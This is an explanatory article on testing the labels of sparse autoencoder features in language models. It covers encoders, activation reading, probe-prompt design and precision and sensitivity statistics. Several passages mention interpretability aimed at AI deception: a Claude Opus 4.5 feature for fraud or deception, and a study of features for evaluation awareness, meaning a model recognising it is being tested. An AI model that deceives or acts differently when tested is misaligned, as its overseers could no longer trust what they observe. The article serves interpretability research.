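# Testing sparse autoencoder features in language models with probe prompts and co-activation

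## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what its label claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. As the language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, whose entries have no obvious meaning. The SAE rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or bugs in computer code, so researchers label each one with a short description of what it responds to.

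A label is a guess, usually based on a small number of texts. Researchers test it by giving the model prompts that should or should not activate the feature, reading the feature's activation on every token, and checking which other features activate at the same time. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists detecting hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by AI agents among the hoped-for uses of this kind of research. A wrong label would mislead anyone who relied on it for such work.

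### From text to activation vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues describe this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, which makes it a natural place to study the model's computation. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, the stream holds 768 numbers per token.

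Attention adds information from the preceding text to a word's vector, so the same word can have different vectors in different sentences. The vector also changes from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* notes that researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. A feature is therefore specific to the autoencoder it came from, and to the place in the model where that autoencoder was trained.

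A single neuron is a poor unit to label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a neuron, which researchers call polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present on any one token. Each neuron, however, contributes to many directions. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine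 Tuning* (2026) still describes it as one.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models that allowed only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token there with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model splits its probability between two tokens in every context, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

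### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two steps. The encoder computes the feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, with $n$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one non-negative activation per feature, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that feature $i$ contributes to the reconstruction. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature its own offset. The activation function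 $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero.

To compute a single feature's activation, the encoder subtracts the baseline, takes the dot product of the result with the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds the feature's offset and applies $\sigma$. If two features have activations of 3.1 and 0.8 and all the others are zero, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + 3.1\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$.

Lieberum and colleagues write the encoder without the subtraction, as $\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. The function is the same because, after training, they fold the baseline into the offset by replacing $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}$. Anyone who loads their weights and subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ again will get wrong activations. They call a unit of the autoencoder a "latent" and reserve "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. Most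 other authors call the unit a "feature" and leave open whether it matches anything in the model.

Three ways of enforcing sparsity are common, and they give a zero slightly different meanings. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and added an L1 penalty to the training loss, a charge proportional to the sum of the activations. Since the penalty falls on size, it also shrinks activations that ought to be large. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$ that it learns in training. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes it as

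$$\text{JumpReLU}(z;\theta) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Lieberum and colleagues train their JumpReLU autoencoders on the loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$. The first term is the reconstruction error, $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of features that fire, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one.

A threshold above zero helps screen out interference from other features whose directions are not quite perpendicular to the feature's own. In a toy case from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), tokens that lack the concept score around 0 along the feature's direction, with a standard deviation of 1 because of this interference. Tokens that have the concept score around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cutoff at 0 lets through half of the tokens that lack the concept. With the same numbers, a cutoff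 at 1 would let through about 16% of them and keep about 98% of the tokens that have it. A plain ReLU could apply that cutoff with a negative offset, but it would also subtract 1 from every remaining activation.

The TopK design is awkward for testers because a feature can be zero on a text that contains its concept if $K$ other features scored higher there.

### Width, L0 and density

The width of an autoencoder is its number of features, $M$. Its L0 is the average number of features that fire on a token. A feature's density is the share of tokens in a large corpus on which it fires. The features' densities add up to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the width. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an average L0 close to 100 for the standard Gemma Scope autoencoders, a widely used public set. At a width of 16,384, the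 average density is therefore about 0.6%.

Individual features fire at rates far from the average. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, considers an autoencoder healthy when most features fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. He treats features that fire on more than one token in 100 as suspect, because they help the reconstruction a great deal and seem generally uninterpretable. Dead features never fire. Rare features are harder to test, since one that fires once in 100,000 tokens will fire only about ten times in a million tokens of text.

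The features available to label depend on an autoencoder's width, which is the number of features it has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of March 2024. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A feature labelled in one autoencoder may therefore have no exact counterpart in another of different width.

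### How a feature gets its label

Most labels start from a list of the texts that activated the feature most strongly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) followed the usual method in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and collected the 16 top-activating contexts for each of 36,864 features. They then had the language model GPT5-mini describe each feature in a short phrase. To show GPT5-mini which token had activated the feature, they wrapped that token in double angle brackets. Some of the resulting labels describe the brackets, probably because GPT5-mini treated them as part of the text. One feature, for example, is labeled as capturing interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup".

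That sort of slip is easy to spot. A more serious problem is that the list includes only texts on which the feature fired, so it can't show when the feature fails to fire. Suppose a feature responds to only half of all mentions of bridges. Its top twenty texts will all mention bridges, just as they would if it responded to every mention, so reading them can't distinguish the two cases.

A top-activating list also leaves out weak activations, and Bloom warns that top-activating examples "can be very misleading". Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in the one-layer model of 2023. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 98% when the activation was above 5 and 25% when the feature was barely active, so someone who read only the top texts would have thought the feature detected Arabic almost perfectly.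 In a random sample, the feature also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

### Three claims in one label

The claim that a feature represents a concept C has three parts: the feature fires where C is present, it fires on little else, and the model uses it, so that changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in a way that fits C. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

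To test whether the feature fires on C, a researcher measures its sensitivity, the share of texts containing C on which it fires. These texts must be gathered because they contain C, without looking at the feature first. To test whether it fires on little else, the researcher measures its specificity, the share of texts without C on which it does not fire. The hardest test here is the near miss, a text that resembles C in wording or topic but does not contain it. Reading activations is not enough to show that the model uses the feature, so the researcher also has to intervene, either by setting the feature to zero (ablation) or by raising it (steering), and watch the output. Bricken and colleagues explain that this needs its own test because an autoencoder learns from activations alone, so a feature could in theory reflect a pattern in the training text that plays no part in the network's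 function.

The early Anthropic papers use "specificity" to mean how often the concept is present when the feature fires, which statisticians call precision. For rare concepts, precision can be much lower than specificity in the statistical sense. For example, a feature that fires on every Arabic token and, by mistake, on one in a thousand of all other tokens has a statistical specificity of 99.9%. But when Arabic makes up 0.13% of the text, only about 57% of the feature's firings fall on Arabic.

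Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python function, and they used further prompts to choose between several possible labels. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on a division by zero, so they described it as responding to a broad variety of code errors, not just typos. When they forced the feature's activation high on a prompt of bug-free code, the model produced an error message for a bug that was not there. They did not show that the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspected that other features respond to some of them.

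That gap is present throughout the paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* sets out to establish precision and influence on the output for the features it presents. Templeton and colleagues say they had more difficulty with sensitivity because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. In 2023 the Anthropic team had avoided this problem by picking concepts that a simple rule can recognise, such as a script or a string of DNA letters, but no such rule exists for deception or inner conflict.

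The prompts in the code-error case are probe prompts, texts that a researcher writes or chooses to check whether a feature's activation matches its label. A linear probe, despite the similar name, is a classifier. A researcher marks which examples contain a concept, then fits weights that predict this from the model's activations. The classifier can also take SAE features as inputs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a method called sparse probing, which picks the best one, two or five features for each of 113 classification tasks and fits a logistic regression on them. Sparse probing measures the classifier's accuracy, while running a probe prompt involves no fitting and gives the activation of a feature whose weights are already fixed.

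### The public autoencoders

Training an autoencoder for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so most studies of labels and co-activation use a few public sets. Bloom released the GPT-2 Small set in February 2024. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which contains more than 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out on 19 December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces tools for every size of the Gemma 3 models, including the versions tuned for chat, and says that a newer training technique fixes certain flaws found in the original. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give the technical details.

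| Set | Models | Where the autoencoders read | Width | L0 | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small | residual stream, 12 layers | 24,576 | 12 to 71, depending on layer | ReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,384 to about 1 million | several per location | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | about 16,000 to 1 million | targets from 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |

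Two studies of the same model can therefore use quite different features. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the chat models, generally recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for residual-stream work with Gemma Scope 2.

Most people encounter these features on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts all three sets and lets visitors browse individual features without running code. It also records how each autoencoder was trained, which a tester should check before writing prompts. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, the page for one of the GPT-2 Small autoencoders, lists a context size of 128 tokens, so a probe prompt of several paragraphs would be longer than the contexts used in training.

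## Reading a feature's activation token by token

To run a probe prompt, a tester first splits it into tokens with the model's tokeniser. The model processes the tokens up to the layer that the autoencoder reads, and the tester saves the activation vector at every position. The encoder converts each vector into a list of feature activations. These lists form a table with one row per token and one column per feature. A ten-token prompt and a GPT-2 Small autoencoder give a table of 10 rows and 24,576 columns, in which nearly every entry is zero.

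Layer numbers can be confusing because they don't mark the same point in every set of autoencoders. According to the settings on Neuronpedia, the GPT-2 Small autoencoder for layer N reads the residual stream just before that layer, while the Gemma Scope one reads it just after.

### The token that fires and the word that caused it

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens in the prompt don't affect its row. The table below shows invented activations for three features on the sentence "The bank by the river had flooded." The first row is for a marker that should come at the start of the input to many models.

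| Token | River feature | Banking feature | Flood feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " bank" | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| " by" | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| " the" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| " river" | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| " had" | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| " flooded" | 3.0 | 0 | 8.6 |
| "." | 0.9 | 0 | 2.0 |

The banking feature fires on " bank" even though the sentence is about a riverbank. At that point the model has processed only "The bank", and the financial meaning is a reasonable guess. If the sentence began "The river bank", the model could use "river" to interpret " bank".

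The river feature also fires on " had" and " flooded", though neither word refers to a river. Attention has probably carried information forward from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A tester can check this by replacing "river" with "office" and running the sentence again. If the activation on " flooded" disappears, it depended on "river". Someone who looked only at the words where the feature fires might instead conclude that it responds to past-tense verbs.

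### Thresholds, maxima and means

To decide whether a feature fired on a prompt, the tester has to reduce its activations on individual tokens to a single yes or no. If we leave out the start marker for now, the river feature fires on four of the eight remaining tokens at a threshold of 0, and only on " river" at a threshold of 5. At a threshold of 8 it doesn't fire at all, so the tester would record a miss on a sentence that mentions a river.

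The same threshold can be high for one feature and low for another, because features have different ranges. One remedy is to divide each activation by the highest value the feature reaches in a large corpus. Suppose the banking feature's corpus maximum is 8 and the river feature's is 60. The banking feature reaches 78% of its maximum, while the river feature reaches only 13%, even though its raw activation was higher.

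That comparison is misleading if the 60 comes from the start marker. If the river feature never exceeds 12 on an ordinary word, its activation on " river" is 63% of its normal range. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that some features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reach their listed maximum only on the beginning-of-text marker. A tester should therefore find out which token produced a maximum before dividing by it.

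Raw activations also depend on the length (norm) of the model's activation vector. The encoder takes a dot product, so doubling a vector's length without changing its direction doubles the result. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones that score only a vector's direction. It reports that ordinary features with no close match in the direction-only set fired 22 times more on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors than on the quarter with the shortest. The corresponding figure for the direction-only autoencoders was 4.7. Some features may therefore cross a raw threshold more because of the vector's length than because of the text's content.

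The tester must also choose how to combine the tokens:

| Summary of the eight tokens | River feature | Banking feature | Flood feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens above 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Maximum | 7.5 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Mean | 1.65 | 0.96 | 1.33 |

The flood feature ranks first by maximum activation, and the river feature ranks first by mean activation or by the number of tokens it fires on. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of how to make models less toxic, used two of these rankings to look for relevant features. It ran a string of offensive terms through the autoencoder and selected the five features with the strongest activations and, separately, the ten that fired on the most tokens. A manual check of the labels left three to eight features per layer for each method.

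A feature's mean activation falls as a prompt gains tokens on which the feature is inactive. If 92 tokens of unrelated text followed the river sentence and the river feature did not activate on them, its mean would drop from 1.65 to 0.13, while its maximum would stay at 7.5. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer text offers more chances for a stray activation. A feature that fires on 0.6% of tokens, the average density worked out earlier for a Gemma Scope autoencoder, would fire at least once in about 6% of ten-token texts and 45% of hundred-token texts if its firings were independent. Real firings tend to cluster, so the second figure is probably too high, but a tester should still compare maxima between texts of similar length.

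Averages over many prompts can be misleading in another way. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". For each layer-8 feature, they took the mean activation over the last three tokens. One feature, which Neuronpedia labels as references to cryptographic keys, averaged 10.28 on the 61 prompts the model got wrong and 0.18 on the 239 it got right. They describe it as firing about 56 times more strongly on the failures.

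But the feature was above zero on only 42 of the failures and 3 of the successes. Its average activation on those prompts was about 15 in both groups, so the 56-fold difference comes almost entirely from how often it fired. It fired on 45 prompts in total, which is also the number of prompts in which the object was "the keys" instead of a drink or a book.

### Tokens that distort the reading

The 60.0 on the start marker is invented, but large values there are normal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the vector at the first position is generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions. This holds in GPT-2 Small except in the early layers and the final layer.

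The start marker's position matters more than the marker itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. In nearly all the models tested, this produced huge activations whatever the token was. If the software doesn't add a start marker, the first word of the prompt is in that position, and the row for that word becomes unreliable.

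Including the first row would distort the river example by raising the feature's maximum to 60 and its mean to about 8.1. The maximum would also be at least 60 on a sentence about tax law, because the marker's row is the same in every prompt. Testers usually exclude the first row for this reason, but that isn't always enough, because periods and newlines can cause similar distortion. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that excluding that row removes most of the distortion in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly any in Qwen 2.5 7B.

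Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " coffee" in the middle of a sentence and "coffee" at the start of a prompt are different tokens with different initial vectors. Neuronpedia lists " Testing" and "Testing" separately on one feature's page, with scores of 2.13 and 2.02 for how much the feature promotes each as the next token. A tokeniser may also split a word into pieces. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes a layer-2 feature that fires on "c" when the tokeniser has split it from the front of a longer word. A tester should look at the tokens before concluding that a feature has missed a word.

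Shortening a prompt can stop a feature from firing by removing context it needs. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tested the layer-8 features of GPT-2 Small on single tokens and found that 76% fired on at least one of them. A minority of features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A one-word probe prompt will return zero for such a feature, however good the label is. A reader commenting on *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* gave a plausible example, a number feature in Gemma 2B that might fire on "94" only when the surrounding text suggests a year. The reader was guessing from the feature's examples, and nobody in the discussion tested it.

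Chat models normally receive a message inside a template, which places markers showing who is speaking before the user's words. The same sentence can produce different activations with and without the template, so a tester should use the same format as the label's example texts. For the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, Neuronpedia draws the examples for one set of features from chat conversations, in 512-token stretches. Those features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the autoencoder, but the same precaution applies.

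### Reading activations on Neuronpedia and in code

A feature page on Neuronpedia shows the feature's labels, the texts that activated it most, its density and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses most. Feature 9655 in the second of the GPT-2 Small autoencoders has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as references to the term "Boilerplate", and GPT-4o mini described it as references to the term "Bo". The promoted tokens include "iler" and "olean", which would complete "Boiler" and "Boolean". This suggests that the feature responds to the fragment "Bo" at the start of various words, and that the first label covers only one of them.

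A visitor can check this by typing new text into the page. Neuronpedia runs the text through the model and shows the feature's activation on each token. Good texts to start with are "Boilerplate", "Boolean", the name "Bo", and a sentence about standard contract wording that avoids the word "boilerplate". The site's founders call this kind of test only "a weak form of red teaming" (a deliberate search for failures) in *announcing neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*.

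*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced another tool, a search that lists the strongest features on each token of a passage. By default, it ranks features by the number of tokens they fire on, but users can rank them by maximum activation instead. Users can also hide very dense features and the start marker, whose values can "drown out other results". On a passage about the Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references.

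Lin also used the site's API to test a feature that seemed to fire on words beginning with "z". It fired on all 427 such words from an English Scrabble list. This is good evidence of the feature's sensitivity to isolated words, but he reports no matching test on words beginning with other letters, so the result provides little evidence about its specificity.

For larger tests, researchers usually run the model themselves. SAELens is an open-source Python library that loads the public autoencoders, and SAELens' *Usage Guide* gives the commands needed to build the table. Adapted to the river sentence and Gemma 2 2B, they look like this:

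```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id="layer_12/width_16k/canonical",
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
)

tokens = model.to_tokens("The bank by the river had flooded.")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
table = cache["blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"][0]

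column = table[1:, 1000]   # feature 1000, without the first row
fires = column > 0
```

The numbers should match Neuronpedia's, apart from small rounding differences, if the model, autoencoder and tokens are the same. The third line uses "no_processing" because the library's default loading method changes the model's activations, and SAELens warns that this may break an autoencoder trained on the original ones. With the default method, the code would still run and print a table, but the values could be wrong.

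### A walkthrough on GPT-2 Small

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* is an informal example of how these choices affect a result. The author wrote 70 short texts, ten in each of seven categories, including mathematics, Python code, web addresses and casual conversation. For each category, the author took the five features with the highest peak activations and counted the texts on which each feature's activation exceeded 5.0. A feature's score was its count inside the category minus its count outside. A category counted as having a specialist if its highest-scoring feature had a positive score.

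The author found almost no specialists in the first run because of two errors. The code padded short texts with blank tokens to make all the texts equally long, then included the blanks in the average. It also averaged the model's vectors before encoding them. The order matters because the encoder sets negative values to zero. If a feature scores 6 on one token and −10 on another before that step, encoding first gives activations of 6 and 0, with a mean of 3. Averaging first gives −2, which the encoder sets to 0, so the feature appears never to have fired. After fixing both errors, the author found specialists for all seven categories at each of the four layers tested.

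The token-by-token readings cast doubt on the obvious labels. The mathematics specialist fired mainly on operators such as "+" and "=", including those in Python code. The Python specialist fired on closing brackets, colons and keywords such as "for" and "if". It also fired on some mathematical expressions with brackets. The author concluded that these features detect syntax and symbols rather than topics.

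This is weak evidence for any general claim about features. The author chose and scored the specialists on the same 70 texts, and four of the seven categories had scores of only 1 or 2. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, also rejected it automatically under a rule against work that relies on language models. The author reports that specialists were mostly stronger in deeper layers, but the fixed threshold of 5.0 may explain part of that. The highest activation rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11, so the threshold was much easier to pass at layer 11.

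The readings don't fully support even the conclusion about syntax. A feature that fires on a plus sign may still depend on the mathematical text before it, just as the river feature fired on " flooded" because of an earlier word. Telling the two explanations apart would require prompts with mathematical text but no symbols, such as a proof written entirely in words, and prompts with symbols but no mathematical text, such as a phone number with a plus sign.

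## Building a set of probe prompts and scoring the result

The proof in words and the phone number are useful tests because the two explanations predict different activations on them. A probe set is a larger collection of such texts, divided into groups. Each group can rule out a different explanation for why a feature seems to match its label. The table gives invented texts for a feature labelled "apologies".

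| Group | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in varied wording | "Forgive me, I should have called." | The feature fires only on the word "sorry" |
| Near misses | "I'm sorry for your loss." | The feature fires on "sorry" whatever it means |
| Unrelated texts | "Add two eggs and stir." | The feature fires on almost any text |
| Minimal pairs | "I'm sorry I hurt you." / "I'm sorry he hurt you." | The feature fires on something else the positives share, such as an emotional tone |

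### Choosing the texts

If every positive contained "sorry", a feature that detected only that word would get a perfect score. The positives should therefore vary in vocabulary, length and style, and sometimes in language. Templeton and colleagues tested their Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, after removing any English in parentheses. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature on each sentence they show.

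According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), most researchers get their positive examples from a feature's label, either by generating texts that fit it or by searching a dataset for them. A low score may then mean that the feature is unreliable, or that it responds reliably to something narrower than the label, such as apologies for being late when the label is "apologies".

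Near misses are harder to write, because the tester has to guess what else the feature might be responding to. Language models can help to write them, or a tester can insert words typical of the concept into unrelated text. A feature in Claude Opus 4.5 shows why near misses matter. Anthropic describes it in the model's 2025 system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, as a feature for fraud or deception. Its top examples involved scams, often with someone using a false identity, but it also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call-centre trainees. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the roleplay as deceptive.

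The feature might instead respond to assumed identities, whether or not anyone is deceived. To help separate these explanations, the probe set could include text about an actor preparing for a part and text about an accountant falsifying figures under her own name. A deception feature should fire on the accountant text but not on the actor text, and an assumed-identity feature should show the opposite pattern.

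Unrelated texts are best drawn at random from a large corpus, because someone who makes them up will probably write tidy sentences and leave out the price lists, computer code and legal notices that a model also processes. The tester then has to remove any sampled texts that contain the concept.

A minimal pair keeps everything the same except the concept. The two sentences about being hurt differ by one word, and only the first is an apology. Later words don't affect earlier tokens, so the activations can differ only from the changed word onwards. A tester who takes the maximum over the whole sentence may therefore miss the difference. For the same reason, the forum post *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* recommends reading the last token in most sentences.

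Code provides some of the cleanest pairs because its meaning is exact. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on the function name "bar" when the function added numbers, but not when it multiplied them. The feature also fired when "bar" called another function that did the addition. The name was the same in each case, so the feature could not have been responding to the name alone.

Templates can produce pairs in bulk. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses sentences like those of Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in which John and Mary go to the store. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first. A program can change one attribute without changing the others. The disadvantage, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda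 acknowledge, is that such sentences are much more uniform than ordinary text.

A badly matched pair of prompts can be worse than none. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how attention moves information inside a model, warns against comparing a prompt that contains the correct answer with one that doesn't. Such a comparison partly measures whether the answer appears in the prompt, and it gives a large, clean effect in the predicted direction, so an experimenter would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

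### Fixing the rules before reading the activations

Before running the model, the tester should write down which texts the feature ought to fire on, which tokens to read and what activation counts as firing. The tester should also decide how to classify borderline texts, such as "Sorry to bother you, is this seat free?", which could be a positive or a near miss. A tester who decides after seeing the activation will be tempted to choose the answer that suits the label.

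The forum post on Gemma 3 followed this rule when testing features for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. The post ranked the scenarios by realism before looking at any activations. If the ranking had come afterwards, a scenario could have been called realistic because the features had low activations on it, which would have made the result circular.

If a tester tries ten activation thresholds and reports the best one, part of its advantage over the others comes from quirks of the texts used and will disappear on new ones. It is safer to set the threshold in advance, for example at a tenth of the feature's highest activation on ordinary corpus text, or to choose it on a separate batch of prompts.

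If the tester changes a feature's label after the test, the new label needs a new set of probe prompts, with its own near misses. Suppose the "apologies" feature also fires on condolences, and the tester renames it "expressions of regret". The new label may well be right, but the same prompts can't confirm it because the tester chose it to fit them.

### From counts to rates

Suppose the tester writes 40 positives, 40 near misses and 40 unrelated texts, and the feature fires on 34, 10 and 1 of them. Its sensitivity is 34/40, or 0.85. Its specificity is 0.75 on the near misses and 0.975 on the unrelated texts. Pooling the two groups gives 0.86, but that figure depends on the ratio of near misses to unrelated texts, so it is better to report the two specificities separately.

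Precision within the set is the share of firings that fall on positives: 34 out of 45, or 0.76. Makelov and colleagues combine precision $P$ and sensitivity $R$, which they call recall, into a single number, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score here is 0.80. Makelov and colleagues treat a score above 0.8 as a clear interpretation, and they found many features that passed. They scored a range of possible interpretations for each feature and kept the best, so some of the scores may be slightly too high. All their test texts came from the same kind of template, so the scores don't measure how often those features fire on other text.

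As in the Arabic example, precision will be lower in real text, where the concept is far rarer than in a probe set with equal groups. The table applies the rates from the probe set to 10,000 texts, assuming that 1% contain an apology, 3% are near misses and 96% are unrelated.

| Group | Fired in the probe set | Rate | 95% interval | Texts out of 10,000 | Expected firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
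| Positives | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% | 100 | 85 |
| Near misses | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14% to 40% | 300 | 75 |
| Unrelated | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% | 9,600 | 240 |

The feature would fire on 400 texts, of which only 85 would contain an apology. Its precision would be about 0.21, down from 0.76, and its F1 score would be 0.34. Such a feature could still help choose texts for a person to read, since it raises the share of texts containing an apology from 1% to 21%, but it would be a poor basis for counting how often a model apologises.

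More than half of the expected firings come from the unrelated group, where the estimate depends on a single text. The intervals in the table show how uncertain such estimates are. They come from Wilson's formula, in which $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of texts and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

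The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small counts. For 1 in 40, it gives an impossible lower limit of −2.3%.

The precision could be anywhere from 6% to 42%, using Wilson's limits for the unrelated texts and leaving the other two rates unchanged. Forty unrelated texts are far too few for a rare concept. If the feature fired on 25 out of 1,000 instead, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 1.7% and 3.7%, and the precision to between 17% and 26%. Adding these texts takes little work because the tester can draw them from a corpus instead of writing them. The formula assumes that the texts are independent. Forty versions of one template provide less evidence than forty unconnected sentences, so the true uncertainty for a templated set is greater.

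A tester who only wants to measure precision can take a random sample of the feature's firings in a corpus and check how many contain the concept, but measuring sensitivity still requires examples known to contain the concept. Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations per feature and had a language model grade them.

### Searching for a feature that separates two sets of prompts

Researchers often start with a concept and look for a feature that matches it, but one prompt is rarely enough to identify that feature. When Templeton and colleagues looked at the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of landmarks. They found it more effective to keep only the features that fired on every prompt in a set, then discard any that also fired on "negative"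 prompts that lacked the concept.

This reverse search can produce strong matches by chance. If a researcher compares two sets of prompts by running a significance test on each of 16,384 features, with a cutoff of 0.01, about 164 will pass even if no feature is related to the concept. Small sets make the problem worse. With five prompts on each side, an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 252 chance of scoring higher on all five positives than on any of the negatives. If all 16,384 features had distinct activations on every prompt, about 65 would separate the two sets perfectly by chance. The real number would be smaller because most features are zero on most prompts.

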